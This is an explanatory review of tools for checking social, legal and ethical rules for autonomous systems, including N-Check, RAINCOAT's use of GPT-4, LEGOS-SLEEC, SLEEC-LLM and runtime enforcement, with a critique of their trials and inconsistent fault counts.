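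The stakeholders liked the short traces and the highlighted clauses, but they also wanted suggested repairs and a procedure for resolving faults. They would have preferred to use the tool while writing the rules instead of after reviewing them. In the work on proofs, Feng and colleagues held sessions with an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist and a doctor, who also asked for suggested repairs. For eight of the 14 combinations of system and fault type in that study, the repairs drew on every clause the tool had highlighted.

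### Totals that disagree

The paper on N-Check won an ACM SIGSOFT Distinguished Paper Award, but its fault counts are inconsistent. The abstract, which Feng and colleagues also used for their ICSE talk on 18 April 2024, gives 62 issues. The results for the nine systems add up to 68 real faults. The record of repairs should cover the same faults but adds up to 63, because it lists 11 for AutoCar instead of 15 and one for DressAssist instead of two.

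Kolyakov and colleagues later reported 40 issues for 233 rules. They also list a doctor and two engineers among the eight stakeholders, in place of three engineers. The paper on proofs lists 11 situational conflicts for SafeSCAD, where the trial had eight, and one for ALMI, where the trial had three. None of the papers explains the differences, which may reflect different versions of the rules or different ways of counting.

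The 2024 totals all work out to roughly one fault for every four rules, and the figure of 40 works out to one for every six. By any of these counts, the rules still contained many faults after a team had reviewed them. Finer comparisons, such as which system had the most conflicts per rule, are less reliable.

### How much the trial proves

The people who judged the faults and the explanations co-authored the paper, so they had an interest in its success. Feng and colleagues reply that they kept these people separate from the tool's developers throughout the project, and that people debugging their own rules are the users they had in mind. The separation guards against developers writing rules to suit their tool, but it does less to make the praise for the explanations independent. The developers also attended the sessions, so the trial cannot show that a lawyer would understand the output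 without help. The five participants in the later study did not co-author its paper, but some may have taken part in the first trial, since the paper gives only their professions and four of these match.

The trial had no control group that reviewed the same rules for the same amount of time without the tool, so it cannot show how many of these faults another careful reading would have caught. Feng and colleagues leave such a study to future work. They report that the stakeholders estimated that using the tool directly would have saved them at least ten hours of manual review, but the trial did not test this. They also did not compare fault counts with SLEECVAL or AutoCheck because, they say, the tools define faults differently.

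The trial also did not measure missed faults, because nobody had an independent list of the faults in each rule set. For four of the checks, the proofs of correctness largely resolve this problem, as long as the rules and concerns were written as intended. They do not resolve it for situational conflicts, where N-Check is known to miss the transitive kind, or for harms that no stakeholder thought to state. One way to measure missed faults would be to plant known faults in a rule set and count how many the tool and a team of readers each find.

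Feng and colleagues attribute the modest number of faults to the earlier review by hand and the maturity of some of the systems. Because of that review, the trial gives little evidence of how well the tool handles a rough first draft, which is when the stakeholders most wanted to use it. But the review also makes the 20 situational conflicts more impressive, because the people who wrote those rules had already met to look for problems and had missed them.

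## Missing common sense, clearer reports and wider use, 2024 to 2026

N-Check treats the names in a rule as symbols without meaning. In April 2024, three months after publishing the method, Feng and colleagues showed what this costs with two rules for a system that is low on power:

```
when BatteryLow then MuteNotifications
when BatteryLow then SendUserWarning
```

A muted system cannot deliver a warning, but N-Check finds no conflict because nothing in the formula prevents the two events from happening at the same time. It can miss redundancies for the same reason. In DAISY, the hospital triage system, the only users are patients, but the solver treats the events `MeetingUser` and `MeetingPatient` as unrelated triggers. The proofs of correctness don't rule out these oversights, since they cover only what the rules state.

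### Common sense from GPT-4

Their remedy, RAINCOAT, lets a rule set include relationships among its events and measures. Two events may be contradictory, meaning they never occur at the same moment. They may also be equal, or one may imply the other or always come before it. One measure may imply another or rule it out. Stakeholders seldom write these relationships down because they take them for granted, so RAINCOAT uses GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to propose them.

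The prompt lists the events and measures, defines each relation and gives an example. GPT-4 has to justify each answer before giving it, because Feng and colleagues noticed that it contradicted itself less often this way. They also asked for confidence scores but found them artificial and unstable.

A filter then removes conflicting answers. For example, if GPT-4 answers both that closing a door always comes before locking it and that every closing is also a locking, the filter keeps the first answer and drops the second. If the answers imply a relation that GPT-4 did not mention, the filter sends it back as a follow-up question. Consistent answers can still be wrong, so stakeholders vote on the ones that remain.

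For the nine systems in the N-Check trial, GPT-4 proposed 103 relations. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist voted on them, taking 4 to 30 minutes per system, and accepted 53 by majority. About half of the accepted relations were pairs of contradictory events. With the 53 relations added, the checker found 13 new faults in the same rules, and the stakeholders confirmed them all. Seven were redundancies and six were vacuous conflicts, a kind of fault the original trial had not found.

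Nine of the 13 faults were in DAISY's rules, and six of the nine systems had no faults. The stakeholders rejected 19 of GPT-4's 25 proposals for AutoCar. GPT-4 proposed nothing for DressAssist, although that system has 54 events and 42 measures, more than any other. Some of these are very likely related, but the study did not measure how many relations GPT-4 missed.

A vacuous conflict of this kind can be less serious than it sounds, because it may come from a missing deadline rather than a clash of values. DAISY's rule `when MeetingUser then ExamineState` sets no deadline, so the examination is due at the moment of meeting. Once the rule set includes the fact that the two events cannot happen at the same time, DAISY can never meet a user without breaking a rule. Adding "within 10 minutes" removes the conflict.

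Deadlines can also hide a real conflict. If the warning rule above allowed five minutes, the system could mute its notifications at once and send the warning a minute later, when nobody would receive it. The check would pass because it treats rules as contradictory only if they conflict at a single moment. To catch this, the rule set would have to state that muting lasts until somebody reverses it and that no warning can go out in the meantime. RAINCOAT's notation can express both statements, but its automated step does not identify relations between events and measures, so people have to write these statements themselves.

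GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its acceptance rate of about one in two is weak evidence of how current models would perform. A better model would waste less of the voters' time, but somebody who knows the hospital would still have to confirm that every user there is a patient.

### Writing rules with and without the checks

Feng and colleagues also tested whether RAINCOAT helps people write rules from scratch. Two pairs, a philosopher with a psychologist and a lawyer with a doctor, each wrote rules for both Tabiat, the lung-disease app, and Casper, the dementia-care robot. "Guided" in the table means that the pair worked systematically through the system's abilities and the principles that apply to them.

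| System | Pair | Method | Rules | Conflicts and redundancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabiat | Philosopher, psychologist | Unguided, manual review | 19 | 0 |
| Casper | Lawyer, doctor | Guided, manual review | 57 | 36 |
| Casper | Philosopher, psychologist | Guided, automated checks | 26 | 0 |
| Tabiat | Lawyer, doctor | Guided, automated checks | 28 | 0 |

The figure of 36 comes from the paper's table, which lists 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies. The text gives a total of 34, though it repeats the same counts for each.

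Guidance made the rules more comprehensive, but the resulting 57 rules were too many to check by hand. The unguided pair avoided conflicts partly by covering fewer of the app's abilities. The two zeros at the bottom of the table are weaker evidence than they seem, because those pairs kept repairing their rules until the checker found no more problems. Casper's two rule sets also came from different people, and one was less than half the size of the other.

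Automated checking took at least twice as long as guided writing with manual review, but the checks for insufficiency and over-restrictiveness made the participants more confident that they had written enough rules. As in the N-Check trial, the participants were co-authors of the paper.

### A clearer editor

In January 2025 Kolyakov and colleagues presented a new version of LEGOS-SLEEC, designed to address users' complaints about the old one. The old version did not check for typing errors or undefined events, so users had to guess what had gone wrong. Its traces listed every measure at every moment, and the systems in the trial had 25 measures on average. When it reported an insufficiency, it did not show the existing rules that dealt with similar events.

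The new version is a plug-in for IntelliJ, a programming environment. It completes names and marks errors as the user types. For a situational conflict, it shows only the measures that appear in the triggers or defeaters of the conflicting rules, so in the earlier example of the deaf patient who has fallen, the report would leave out `underDressed`. For an insufficiency, it lists the rules that mention the events in the stated concern.

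A philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor each resolved one situational conflict and one insufficiency with each version. All four resolved both kinds of fault faster with the new version, by 23% to 62%.

Differences in difficulty between the faults do not explain the result. Nobody saw the same fault twice, but the faults that one pair resolved with the old version were those that the other pair resolved with the new one, so an easier set would have helped the new version in one pair and the old version in the other. Practice does not explain the result either, because one pair used the new version first and slowed down with the old one. The paper's text and table differ on which pair this was, but the slowdown appears in both accounts.

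Four people is still a very small sample, and they differed greatly. On one conflict, the doctor was faster with the old version than either person using the new one. Kolyakov and colleagues also acknowledge that auto-completion saved time, so the study cannot show how much the clearer reports contributed.

The list of related rules helped when it was short. The list for the body-sensor network BSN had three rules, and participants could tell whether to edit one of them or write a new one. The list for the forest-protection system ASPEN had nine, and reading it was little better than reading the whole set.

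### Suggested repairs

Stakeholders had been asking for suggested repairs since the first trial. Feng and colleagues left them to future work in the RAINCOAT paper, and Kolyakov and colleagues named them as the next step for LEGOS-SLEEC. SLEEC-LLM, which Kleijwegt and colleagues presented in July 2025, suggests repairs, but it works with SLEECVAL instead of N-Check. It gives a language model the rules, their translation into process algebra, SLEECVAL's trace and a plain description of the system. The model describes a scenario in which the conflict occurs, names the rules involved and proposes two repairs, which can add, change, combine or remove rules.

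Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology tested SLEEC-LLM on rule sets with four planted faults each, and had 25 minutes per set. With the tool, both groups fixed all four faults, one in half the time and the other in the full 25 minutes. Without it, each group fixed two before time ran out. Both groups used the tool in the first round, so practice should have helped them in the second, unaided round, though tiredness may have hindered them. Participants found the suggestions helpful but had some trouble with incorrect syntax.

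The unaided groups had only SLEECVAL's raw output, so the study does not show whether a language model would help someone who already has N-Check's highlighted clauses. The study also counted a fault as fixed once the checker stopped reporting it. Deleting the rule that protects a user's refusal would also count as a fix, so stakeholders still have to judge each suggestion.

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, a survey from March 2026, describes no tool that repairs faults fully automatically. In the process it describes, stakeholders resolve the faults themselves, and SLEEC-LLM is the only aid it names for this.

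### Adding the goals behind the rules

A highlighted clause shows where two rules conflict, but not why anyone wanted either rule. Silva Junior, Marsso and three colleagues raised this objection in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (February 2026), arguing that SLEEC rules do not explicitly state the stakeholders' intentions or the links between a norm and the system's ordinary functions. Three of the five had worked on N-Check.

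Their method starts with a model of goals. For BSN, one functional goal is to monitor vital signs, one normative goal is to respect the patient's consent, and one adaptation goal is to adjust monitoring when consent changes. The stakeholders break each goal into tasks. An extension of LEGOS-SLEEC then turns the tasks into rules using templates, including one for events that must stop a task.

The 2024 trial had found no situational conflicts in BSN's rules. The rules generated from the goal model did contain one, between these two:

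```
when StartTrackVitalsOutdoors then PursuingTrackVitalsOutdoors within 300 seconds
when AchievedApplyConsentPartialTrackingProtocol then not PursuingTrackVitalsOutdoors
```

The second rule applies when a patient has limited their consent to partial tracking. Because its ban has no time limit, the two rules as printed conflict only if the new consent takes effect exactly when the 300 seconds run out. The underlying problem is much wider, because the system should not keep tracking outdoors at any time after the patient withdraws permission.

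Two experts in requirements engineering and BSN's engineer met to resolve the conflict. The engineer explained that switching off the sensors would undermine the system's main function. The group agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits it, and they removed the restriction on outdoor tracking, so a patient who had refused full tracking would still be tracked, with safeguards. That compromise may be defensible, but no patient, lawyer or ethicist took part, so the session is weak evidence that the method helps people with different values to reach agreement.

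### A stage in building AI agents

The March 2026 survey, by researchers in York, Toronto and Montréal, places rule checking third in a five-stage process for building AI agents. Developers first list what the agent can do, then write rules with stakeholders, check the rules, build the agent and verify that it obeys them. If they cannot complete a stage, even after returning to earlier ones, they should cancel the project.

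The survey's example is the home-care robot ALMI. One rule requires it to call emergency support within four minutes of finding a person on the floor, but bans the call for four minutes if the person does not assent. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the ban would block the call for the person who needs help most. The survey classes this as over-restrictiveness and limits the ban to people who are responsive. The robot then needs a way to detect responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?", so the developers must return to the first stage. N-Check can help only after someone notices the gap, because nobody can state a purpose about unresponsive people without a measure of responsiveness.

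The same ban can block the call after a smoke alarm, which here is due within two minutes. The survey proposes shortening the ban to one minute, but under N-Check's definitions a situational conflict remains. Suppose the alarm sounds at minute 0 and the robot has not yet called when, at minute 1, it finds a conscious person on the floor who refuses help. The ban then blocks the call until minute 2, which is the deadline for making it. Running the check again after the repair would have revealed this conflict. Combining the shorter ban with an exception for fires already in progress would remove it.

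Most of the unsolved problems in the survey lie outside rule checking. Developers still have little guidance on turning a principle such as dignity into rules for a particular machine, or on deciding when a rule set has enough exceptions. Engineers also have to reconcile consent, which may last for days or weeks, with robot sensors that work in fractions of a second. After deployment, an agent may need to adapt to a user's culture or preferences without losing the guarantees its developers established beforehand.

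The same research groups have begun teaching these methods. Marsso, Getir Yaman and colleagues gave a tutorial, *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements*, at ICSE in April 2025. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and five colleagues, 2026), a tutorial written for the formal methods conference FM in May 2026, uses the dressing robot to explain how to write rules, check them and verify a design against them. The tutorials suggest that the developers consider their tools ready for other people to use, but do not show that companies have adopted them.

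### Other treatments of SLEEC rules

Researchers at the Gran Sasso Science Institute in Italy have developed several alternatives. Troquard and colleagues argue on linguistic grounds that "unless" lifts a duty without imposing a ban, which is how N-Check reads it. For example, a speaker can say "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" and add, without contradiction, that she may attend remotely when she is in Rome. The original sentence may suggest that she stays away when she is in Rome, but that is not part of its meaning. They also studied the computational complexity of reasoning with such rules and showed how to implement them in logic programming languages such as Prolog. Their translation is simpler than N-Check's, partly because it has no deadlines.

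Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, question whether a condition such as "dressed" is simply true or false. In their example, a top scores 0.4 and trousers 0.5, so a user wearing both counts as dressed if they set the threshold at 0.8. A similar score for distress combines age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. They work through only one case, with numbers chosen for illustration, but their criticism applies to N-Check, which takes the value of `underDressed` as given and cannot check whether the robot's assessment is sensible.

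A third line of work enforces the rules while the robot is running. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate program that monitors the robot's readings, works out which obligation applies and instructs the robot to carry it out. Developers still have to check the rules for conflicts beforehand, for example with the logic behind N-Check.

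De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, tested the program with nine rules for a rehabilitation robot. It chose the correct obligation in all 750 test cases, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds. The tests used simulated readings, so they did not show whether a robot could recognise the test situations itself. The prototype on a real humanoid robot does not yet support time limits, so it cannot enforce a rule such as "call support within two minutes".
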